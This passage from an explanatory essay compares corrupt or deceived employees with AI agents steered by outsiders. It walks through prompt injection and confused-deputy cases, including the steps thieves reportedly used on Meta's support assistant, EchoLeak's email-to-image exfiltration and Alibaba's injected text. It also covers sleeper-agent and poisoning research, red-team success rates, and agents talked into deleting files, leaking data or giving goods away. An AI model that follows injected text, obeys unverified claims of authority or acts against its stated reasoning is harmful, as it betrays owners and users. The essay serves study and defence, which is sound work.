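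An independent record may work better than an inspection. In a Danish study that Olken and Pande cite, taxpayers evaded tax on 37% of the income that only they reported, but on 0.3% of the income that someone else also reported. A similar safeguard is to require a code from the customer's old phone before a SIM swap.

### Approval by a second person

Suppose 1% of staff are corruptible, and every sensitive change needs one employee to request it and another, picked at random, to approve it. The chance that both are corruptible is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000.

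This figure is right for a random pair, but a recruiter looks for a corruptible employee first. Once the recruiter has found one, the chance that a random approver is also corruptible is 1 in 100. That is still good protection, especially since each failed attempt shows a suspicious request to an honest colleague. But if those colleagues decline and tell no one, the insider can keep trying, and after 100 attempts the chance that they have reached a corruptible approver is 63%.

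The protection gets much weaker if the insider or recruiter can choose the approver. With 20 possible approvers, there is an 18% chance that at least one is corruptible, and the recruiter only needs to find that one. A broker who already knows two corrupt people in the same department can skip the search.

It also gets weaker if the two people share a grievance. Suppose all of the company's corruptible staff work in one unhappy department, which has 5% of the workforce, and 20% of that department is corruptible. The company-wide figure is still 1%. But if approvers come from the same department as the person asking, the chance that a random pair is corruptible is 1 in 500, which is 20 times as high as if approvers were drawn from the whole company. If a recruiter already has one insider in the unhappy department, the chance that the approver is also corruptible is 1 in 5.

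Honest approvers who don't read requests are a bigger problem than any of these. If 30% of approvers click "approve" without reading, a corrupt request gets through about 31% of the time, almost always because the approver was careless rather than corrupt.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) explains why a supervisor may side with the people they supervise. In one example, an engineer checks a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports to the owner, who can't judge the quality. If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If they can secretly do each other favours, the reports become worthless and the owner might as well not employ the engineer. The favours needn't involve money. For instance, a foreman who covers for his workers gets less trouble from them,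 and it is hard to prove that they made a deal.

Tirole expects such arrangements to be easier to keep up the longer people work together, which would explain why organisations rotate supervisors and hire outside consultants. This suggests choosing second approvers from another team and changing them often.

Laboratory experiments on requiring a second approval have had mixed results. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had one player offer a bribe either to a single official or to two officials who had to agree. If the two still disagreed after a second vote and a minute of online chat, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal. Pairs nonetheless made more corrupt deals than single officials, although they should have made fewer if the two had decided independently. The wish to make money dominated their chats, and pairs were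 better than individuals at keeping up a profitable exchange with the briber.

Unlike randomly chosen strangers, however, the two officials in each pair worked together for ten rounds and could talk before the final decision. In one version, each also received as much as a single official would have. Tirole would expect collusion under these conditions.

*How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found in an experiment that requiring two people did reduce corruption, because it made the briber less certain of the outcome. But the benefit disappeared when the briber could use a go-between who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. This is a further reason to worry about the brokers that TrendAI describes, who presumably know their insiders' prices. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) instead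 put the second person on the briber's side, which made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

Requiring a second approver can raise the price of a bribe even if both approvers are corrupt. Olken and Pande explain that when a briber needs two officials and each sets a price separately, the total is more than a single official would charge. When either official can do the job, they compete and the price falls, which fits the low price of SIM swaps.

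## AI agents steered by outsiders

Programs can hold permissions too, and an outsider can misuse them without bribing anyone. Programmers knew this long before AI agents existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

### A compiler with two kinds of authority

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. If a customer named a file, the compiler would write debugging information to it. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them in its own folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.

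The company's billing records were in the same folder. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging information there. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the debugging information replaced the billing records. If the customer had tried to change the file directly, the operating system would presumably have refused.

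Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources. It should have used the customer's authority to save the debugging information and Tymshare's to save the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. The term now covers any program tricked by a less privileged party into using its own authority on that party's behalf.

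One obvious fix was to have the compiler refuse to write to the company's folder, but some people had good reasons to put output there. Another was to have it refuse to write to the billing file, but the folder held other sensitive files too, and somebody would have had to keep a list of them up to date. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

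Hardy's solution was the "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer without permission to change the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

### Why an AI agent is easier to confuse

An AI agent is also a deputy, because it uses its owner's permissions while handling requests and documents from other people. But the language model inside the agent receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any email or web page the agent has opened as one stream of text, and predicts what text should come next. The developer can add labels to show where an email starts and ends, but the labels are part of the same text.

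In prompt injection, an outsider writes text that the model treats as an instruction, although the developer meant it only as material to read. Suppose a company uses an AI model to score job applications. A candidate can hide a line in their CV, in white letters on a white background, that tells the model to approve the application. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV.

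This example is close to one in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security staff who assumed that prompt injection was a new form of an old problem with a known fix.

The old problem is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, so a visitor who types SQL instead can make the database run it. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

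David C argued that nobody can do the same for a language model, because a model has no separate channel for commands. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. In his view, these measures only try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself doesn't make, and it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection. He called the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The owner of an AI agent can make attacks less likely and less damaging, but can't rule them out as a programmer could with Hardy's compiler.

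David C's reasoning applies to current language models, and somebody may yet design one that keeps instructions separate from data. He also compared what is likely to happen with the history of SQL injection, an attack that is nearly 30 years old. By his account, it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it became rare only after a decade of break-ins. He fears a similar wave now that companies are adding AI to most of their software.

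### Asking the agent and leaving text for it

An outsider can attack an agent directly or indirectly. In a direct attack, the outsider talks to the agent, for example in a customer-support chat. In an indirect attack, the outsider puts instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working for somebody else.

Direct and indirect attacks exploit different mistakes by the agent. A support agent is supposed to act on what customers type, so in a direct attack it is right to treat the text as a request, and its mistake is granting something the customer isn't entitled to. In an indirect attack, the agent's mistake is treating the text as a request at all, because the text comes from someone who isn't its user, such as the author of an email it reads.

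Phoning or messaging an employee is the human version of a direct attack. An indirect attack is more like slipping a forged memo into the employee's in-tray. The outsider doesn't have to know who will read it, or be present when they do. Instructions on a public web page can reach agents belonging to thousands of owners, much as a Telegram advertisement reaches thousands of employees, though the owners probably never see the page.

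### Meta's support assistant

The best-documented large-scale case of outsiders misusing a company's AI agent began in spring 2026 and involved only direct requests.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced an AI support assistant widely on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised to resolve account problems "from start to finish", and listed resetting passwords and updating profile settings among the assistant's functions. Most of these functions applied to Facebook at first, with Instagram to follow. Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either service, and so hadn't proved who they were, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

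The attackers wanted other people's Instagram accounts. Short usernames, such as common first names, are scarce and sell for large sums. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video on Telegram showed the method. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home town. The attacker then started a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant, claimed to own the account, and asked the assistant to link it to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which the attacker could use to set a new password.

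The code failed as a safeguard because it only proved that the attacker could read their own email. A code texted after a SIM swap has the same weakness, since the attacker receives it.

Some attackers apparently faced an extra identity check requiring a video of the account's owner. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes how they reportedly passed it by running the owner's public photos through an AI video generator. That detail comes from the blog The CyberSec Guru, and Meta hasn't confirmed it.

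It is unclear when the attacks started. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. The CyberSec Guru found late-March Telegram messages about the method, sent within days of the assistant's launch. Either way, attackers had at least six weeks before Meta noticed.

The attackers became less careful over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, when somebody posted pro-Iranian images on the old Obama White House account and the account of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Attackers also took over the cosmetics chain Sephora's account. Meta later accepted that somebody had hacked the Obama account but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them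 Access* reports that some people who lost their accounts said they couldn't find a human at Meta to help.

Meta said in its letter to Nebraska's attorney general that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks and cancelled the reset links the tool had sent. The Decoder reported an emergency fix two days earlier, on 29 May. Meta's date is more likely to be right, since the company was reporting to a regulator about its own system.

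The fix may not have worked immediately. A Meta spokesman said on 1 June that the problem was over, but users reported more stolen accounts the next day. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* quoted members of a Telegram channel who claimed Meta had only removed a button, and that scripts could still contact the assistant without it. These claims may be unreliable, because thieves who sell stolen usernames have a reason to say their method still works.

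### How many accounts, and what Meta said went wrong

The Maine listing gives the number of people affected as 20,225, including 30 in Maine. The true number may be lower. As SecurityWeek pointed out, Meta counted every account without two-factor authentication (a second proof besides the password, such as a texted code) if someone had reset its password through the tool and then probably logged in. Some of those people may have been locked-out owners using the tool as Meta intended.

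It is unclear from the listing whether the total of 20,225 is for the United States or the whole world. Meta reported 37 people in Nebraska, which brings the count for Nebraska and Maine to 67. The two states have about 1% of the American population, so the same rate nationwide would mean roughly 6,700 cases in the United States. This suggests that the total includes other countries, but the estimate is rough because valuable usernames may be concentrated in states like California.

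In *Incident Notification* (2026), the letter to Nebraska dated 5 June, Meta's lawyer Amber Hannah wrote that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". She attributed the fault to "a bug in a separate code path". The system should have rejected a request for a reset link if the email address given didn't match the one on the account. It didn't check this properly, and sent the link to the new address.

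Hannah added that a new password was enough to log in only if the account had no two-factor authentication. The hackers behind the Telegram video told their followers the same thing. The Decoder, however, wrote that attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, and the researcher Jane Manchun Wong said she lost an account that had it switched on. Meta and the hackers seem unlikely to both be wrong about this, so perhaps somebody took Wong's account another way.

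### The same change at a phone company

An AI assistant that sends an attacker a password reset link plays a similar role to a phone-company employee who transfers a customer's phone number to one, and the thefts follow similar steps.

| Step | Bribed employee | Deceived store employee | Meta's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider provides | Money, often $1,000 or more | A forged identity card | A false claim to own the account |
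| Identity check | The employee skips it | The employee makes it, and the forgery passes | The system doesn't properly compare the email addresses |
| Change | Number moves to the attacker's SIM | Number moves to the attacker's SIM | Reset link goes to the attacker's email |
| What the outsider gains | Calls and login codes | Calls and login codes | The Instagram account, if it has no two-factor authentication |
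| Who might notice | The victim, or a colleague | The victim, or the employee | The victim |

The Next Web claimed that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity. An honest, careful agent would have tried, but Verizon employees allegedly moved numbers for people with forged cards, and a bribed employee wouldn't check identity at all. The Next Web itself listed bribes for SIM swaps among the older ways of stealing the same usernames.

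The clearest difference is in money and effort. An attacker targeting Meta didn't have to pay a bribe or forge a card, and needed only a VPN and a few minutes of chat. White's alleged total at AT&T was 29 SIM swaps. If all 20,225 resets were thefts and took place between 17 April and 31 May, the attackers averaged about 460 a day.

This didn't require anyone at Meta to be corrupt, and no one there was in a position to become suspicious. The Tesla employee reported Kriuchkov's offer, and a clerk who received hundreds of requests to send reset links to unfamiliar addresses might have told someone. There is no sign that the assistant alerted anyone, and Meta didn't say in its letter whether the assistant had a way to.

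### Persuaded, or missing a check?

Commentators disagreed about whether this was prompt injection. The Decoder said it was "at its core", because the model couldn't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious one. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots can be persuaded and tricked, just like human support staff. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, thought the attack hardly qualified. He blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to a process that let it skip account recovery entirely.

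One way to decide is to imagine replacing the assistant with a web form with fields for a username and an email address. If the form sent reset links without checking that the address matched the account, the attack would work just as well, and nobody would say that the attacker had persuaded the form. It also helps to imagine keeping the assistant and adding the check. The system would then not have sent the link, however persuasive the attacker was.

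If Meta's account is accurate, the missing check was enough to explain the thefts. Meta has an interest in this explanation, since a bug in one piece of code sounds easier to fix than an assistant that is easily deceived. But the public descriptions of the attack support Meta's account. The attackers lied about who they were and asked for something the assistant had the power to do, without needing to override its instructions or disguise what they wanted.

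The assistant may still be partly at fault. A more suspicious one might have refused to use an email address that had never appeared on the account, but it would also have turned away some honest people, since people often need help because they've lost access to an old email account. Meta hasn't published the assistant's instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether it was supposed to ask for other proof.

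Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy", which fits better than "prompt injection". The attackers couldn't change the accounts themselves, so they got the assistant to use its power to do so. Like Hardy's compiler, the assistant didn't need persuading. It was also a hijacked agent, because it used legitimate permissions for outsiders based on what they told it.

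Later attacks on the assistant may have involved more persuasion. The Decoder relayed a claim that attackers could talk the assistant into a "development mode" and then show it invented evidence that someone had hacked the account. Malwarebytes mentioned another method that used hidden characters. If these methods worked, they were prompt injection in the full sense. Both claims come from The CyberSec Guru, and it isn't known whether anyone lost an account through either method.

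### Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and error messages

Indirect attacks have caused less known harm so far. EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's emails and files. The attacker sent the worker an email containing instructions for Copilot. The worker didn't have to open it. When the worker later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other documents, follow the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The worker's browser would then send the information to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

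EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had harmed no customers. It still shows how an agent's powers can combine. Reading a stranger's email, searching private files and displaying an image are each fairly harmless, but together they let the stranger extract the files.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding such hidden instructions on live websites. One was apparently meant to get a scam advert past an AI system that reviews adverts. Such findings show that someone attempted an attack, but not that any agent followed the instructions.

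Criminals can profit from steering AI agents. The Telegram groups that shared the Meta method also advertised stolen usernames, and the hackers behind the video claimed that some of theirs were worth more than half a million dollars in total. They used the assistant much as SIM swappers use a helpful clerk, as an easy way to get something they already knew how to sell.

The most recent case involved a large company instead of criminals. Around 1 December 2026, a developer in China was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage. After about an hour of ordinary queries, some of Alibaba's servers began returning a long block of English text addressed to the agent instead of normal answers.

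The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text told the agent to send back the user's login name and email address, the computer's internet address, the name of the agent's model, and the address of the project's code. It also asked for the agent's task, operating instructions and list of tools. The developer pointed out that the queries required none of this information.

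On 2 December Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said a high rate of requests had triggered the message as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would use the information only for security. It promised not to send such messages as prompts again. A high request rate doesn't fully explain the developer's tests, in which a single request could bring the text back if it carried the tool's exact identifying string. But the tests came from one person's computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce them.

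The developer gave Alibaba nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba hasn't said whether it received any data. An agent told to trust only known suppliers could still have trusted the text, because it came from a supplier the developer had chosen, over a connection with a valid certificate.

| Event | How the text reached the agent | Type of event | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
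| Meta's assistant, 2026 | Direct chat | Criminal attacks | Stolen accounts, up to 20,225 |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Researchers' demonstration | None |
| Hidden text on websites, 2026 | Web pages | Real attempts | Unclear |
| Alibaba Cloud, 2026 | Error messages | A company's use on a real customer | None shown |

### The human type it most resembles

In most of these cases, the hijacked agent resembles a deceived insider. The attackers told Meta's assistant that an account was theirs, and EchoLeak's email was meant to look like ordinary material. Each agent would have been doing its job properly if the text had been what it appeared to be.

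An owner can apply this comparison without settling whether an AI model has beliefs, by telling the agent who really wrote the text and seeing what it does. A deceived help-desk worker who learns that the caller is a thief will stop resetting the password, while a bribed one already knows and carries on. If the agent stops, it is behaving like a deceived insider. If it keeps helping the outsider, a better identity check won't solve the problem.

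An offer of a reward is harder to classify. Alibaba's text contained both a threat that the server would refuse the agent's requests and an offer of a code that would unlock further ones (Cornelißen, 2026, *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*). This looks like blackmail followed by a bribe, but the agent itself would have gained nothing, since the code would only have let it finish its owner's task. An agent that accepted would be more like an employee who gives a supplier too much information because the supplier says it can't ship the order otherwise. That employee isn't corrupt and may think they are being diligent.

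Suppose an outsider offers an agent money for a customer's file, and the agent sends it even though its owner's instructions forbid releasing it. This agent is much closer to a co-opted insider, because it has legitimate access, serves an outsider, and breaks a rule in its own prompt. It is less certain that the agent "knows" the act is improper, because a model can lose track of a rule in a long text. If the agent had written in its reasoning that the owner forbade this and then sent the file for the money anyway, it would differ from a bribed clerk mainly in having no obvious way to spend the money.

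A false moral reason falls somewhere in between. An outsider might tell a hospital's agent that a patient will die unless it releases their record immediately. An agent that believed this and released the record would break a rule, as would a nurse who did the same. Both would be deceived insiders, because they would think the emergency justified the release and would stop if they learned there was no emergency. An outsider might instead tell no lies about the facts and argue that the hospital is an evil institution whose secrets belong to the public. An agent that agreed and knowingly broke the rule would resemble someone recruited through ideology.

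"Deceived insider" is therefore the best default description of a hijacked agent, but it doesn't fit every case. The same agent might be a deceived insider when one attacker hijacks it and something like a co-opted insider when another does.

### Agents altered before they arrive

An outsider can also tamper with a model during training. The owner then installs an agent that already has a hidden tendency to serve the outsider, perhaps only when a certain word or date appears. The human counterpart is an infiltrator, who was loyal to the outsider before getting the job.

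Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such models in *Sleeper Agents*. The models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Making a model produce gibberish is much less useful to a criminal than making it leak a file, but the result suggests that an outsider may not need access to the developer's systems if the developer trains on public internet text.

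A model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger will probably pass the tests a company runs before giving it permissions, just as an infiltrator with a clean record passes a background check before being hired. Filtering emails and web pages for hidden instructions may not help either, since the trigger can be as ordinary as a date.

A real case would also be hard to recognise. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to upload data to a Beijing server belonging to Alibaba's cloud business while Cohere was testing the model's security. *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that the model did so even though its written reasoning had indicated that it wouldn't. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes the result as rare and quotes Cohere's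 Nick Frosst as saying that such models may contact servers in China "without prompting".

If Cohere is right that nobody prompted the model, it wasn't a hijacked agent. It might be an infiltrator, if somebody trained it to do this. But Cohere competes with Alibaba, and a model trained on a lot of code written for Alibaba's cloud might produce an Alibaba address simply because such addresses were common in that code, as another model might produce an Amazon one. Researchers could test for this by running the same test many times with small changes. An address that varies with the surrounding code would suggest that the model is repeating common patterns from its training code, while one fixed server that appears only under narrow conditions would be much harder to explain innocently.

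## How often AI agents give in, and which defences help

AI companies attack their own agents, or get other people to do it, to measure how easily outsiders could hijack them. Security specialists call this red teaming. The tests usually produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Published rates for models released in 2026 range from 0.1% to over 30%, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests.

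### How a test works

The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, puts attack text in something the agent will read during the task, and chooses the attacker's goal. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes tests in which the attacker wants private information from a user's conversation with the model but hasn't seen the conversation. The same attack text therefore has to work on many different conversations, which is harder than getting the model to misbehave in some general way.

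By the simplest definition, an attack succeeds if the agent takes the harmful action. A large public competition in 2025 also required the agent's final reply to give the user no sign of the attack. This stricter definition lowers the success rate, but it is closer to what a criminal needs, since a user who notices the attack may be able to undo the action.

How often agents give in also depends on whether the attacker can adapt. In a static test, the agent faces a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the agent responded and rewrites the text. Google has automated adaptive testing. In one of its methods, an attacking model proposes a text, gets back a score from the target for how likely the attack is to succeed, and tries to improve the score. A criminal wouldn't normally see such a score, so the method may overstate the danger. Google uses strong attacks anyway,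 because resisting weak ones is little evidence that a model is safe.

### Rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports tests of the model by the security company Gray Swan. In 37 scenarios, attackers tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a computer or send money. Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they had worked on several models.

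| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another company | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | – | – | 24% to 53% |

These rates don't describe the newest models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released others since. They include the model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which came out on 9 November.

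Fable 5.1's rate is also imprecise, because only five of 7,124 runs ended with the agent giving in. With slightly different luck, the rate could have been half or double. In 23% of the runs, a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this made little difference to the rate.

The type of task made a large difference. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, as a person would, and in 0.3% when it wrote code. They never succeeded when it used other software tools directly.

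Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, none of them written for Fable 5.1. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked in recent contests, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the table shows how well models resist attacks designed for other models. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and still fall for new ones.

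Adaptive attackers succeed much more often. VentureBeat reported that they hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts across 129 web-browsing tests, before Anthropic turned on its additional safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If that score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. The two companies' results are not comparable, because their tests used different tasks and attackers. VentureBeat also noted that Google's documentation for Gemini 3 gave no attack success rate.

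In tests OpenAI published later, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A company that tests only direct chat attacks would therefore underestimate how often the model fails.

### Two studies from 2025

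In the 2025 competition, 464 people attacked 13 leading models 272,000 times in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attacks (3.2%) succeeded. Every model gave in to some attacks, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general methods worked in about half of the scenarios and on models from several companies, so an attacker didn't always need to know which model an agent used.

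Opus 4.5 did much worse in another test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that single attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time, more than nine times the rate in the competition. This is probably because the benchmark contained only very strong attacks, while the competition counted every attempt, including bad ideas and first drafts. The benchmark rate is therefore more relevant to a company worried about a skilled criminal.

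*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human red-teamers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

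The inventors had mostly tested their defences on attacks that predated the defences, which wasn't necessarily dishonest. Google's researchers had seen a milder version of this problem a few months earlier. SecurityBrief reported that simple defences for Gemini worked well against basic attacks but less well once the attackers could adapt.

### Trying again

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

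1 − (1 − s)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1%, Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt, that chance would be about 10%, and an attacker would need 693 attempts for an even chance.

Measured results usually fall below the formula, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

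| Model | 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The main reason is probably that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent gives in to 2% of attempts in half of its tasks and never gives in in the other half. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who tries 100 times on a randomly chosen task has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because half of the tasks are safe however often the attacker tries. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 didn't give in once in 200 attempts.

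Attempts can also be linked in a way that helps the attacker, because someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Attackers can learn from each other too. Once a video on Telegram showed how to get Instagram accounts from Meta's support assistant, other thieves could copy the method without having to experiment.

Attacks on different agents tend to succeed or fail together, because thousands of owners may use the same model. If an email has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent and the attacker sends it to 1,000 agents, it will hijack ten on average. But it may work on nearly all of them or on none, since the same model would be processing the same text each time. Employees vary much more in how they respond to the same offer.

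The formula also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of alerting the owner, who then shuts the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is one in eleven. A recruiter facing those odds among employees has the same chance. Anthropic similarly notes that its adaptive tests give attackers more attempts than they would normally get away with. But detection depends on someone watching, and an attacker who is shut out of a public chat may be able to come back under another name.

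### Talking an agent round

Most of these tests involve a single piece of hidden text, whereas human recruiters often take time to win someone over. A few experiments have let people try to manipulate an agent over days or weeks.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several AI agents email accounts, files, access to a chat server and a memory that lasted between conversations. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to make them misbehave. The study describes 11 cases in which something went wrong.

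One researcher complained that an agent had posted people's names without their consent. The agent apologised and offered remedies, but the researcher rejected each as inadequate and asked for more. The agent eventually agreed to delete parts of its memory and to leave the server. Recruiters similarly ask for a small favour before a large one, but the researcher used guilt instead of obligation.

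Other agents gave in much more easily. One refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for it. Someone else took the name of an agent's owner on the chat server. The agent noticed that the account was different in a channel where it already knew the owner, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and deleted its own files on request.

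The study can't show how often attacks succeed, because the researchers were looking for failures and reported the most interesting ones. The agents refused some attacks. But the results suggest that an agent's resistance can depend on fairly superficial things, such as how someone words a request or which channel they use.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. The shop's assets fell from $1,000 to under $800.

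In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added an agent called Seymour Cash to act as Claudius's boss. Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude models, so Seymour Cash probably shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. Anthropic found that making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, helped more than adding a boss.

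Journalists pushed Claudius harder in a trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, described in Stern (2025), *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it made everything free. After Anthropic added the boss agent, the same reporter forged company documents that appeared to suspend the boss's authority, and Claudius made everything free again. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

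These trials resemble recruitment because outsiders kept talking to an agent with real authority until it acted against its owner. But the customers knew they were taking part in an experiment, and many were trying to be funny. Claudius also had little to protect except snacks and a small budget, and Anthropic hadn't told it to expect as much fraud as it met. An agent with access to a bank's customer records would presumably have stricter instructions.

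*Call Me a Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) gives better numbers, though for a chatbot without any permissions. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, either to insult them or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Some requests used a known persuasion technique, such as citing an expert or flattering the model. The model complied with 72% of the requests that used a technique and 33% of those that didn't.

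Getting the model to agree to something milder first, a technique that Burkett recommends for recruiting spies, was especially effective. The model called the user a jerk in 19% of ordinary conversations, but in every conversation where the user had first asked for a gentler insult. Newer models may well be harder to persuade.

Few studies have tested whether AI agents take bribes. Some of the same researchers offered to tip models for answering difficult exam questions correctly, and found that this made no consistent difference to their performance. That doesn't show whether a model would betray its owner for a reward. A proper test would make the same forbidden request many times, with and without an offer, and the offers would include both money and things the agent could use for its task. Without such a test, nobody can put a price on bribing an agent, as Check Point did for phone-company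 staff.

Developers increasingly compare prompt injection to deceiving employees. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that OpenAI had adopted this view, and that sophisticated attempts succeeded about half the time before further security measures took effect. Protection against hidden instructions doesn't necessarily help against a plausible lie. The thieves who used Meta's assistant needed only an unverified claim of authorisation. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was its best yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

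### Protecting an email address

The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. One partner, the NSA (2026), announced it on 30 April and said it covers the particular risks of AI agents and how to reduce them.

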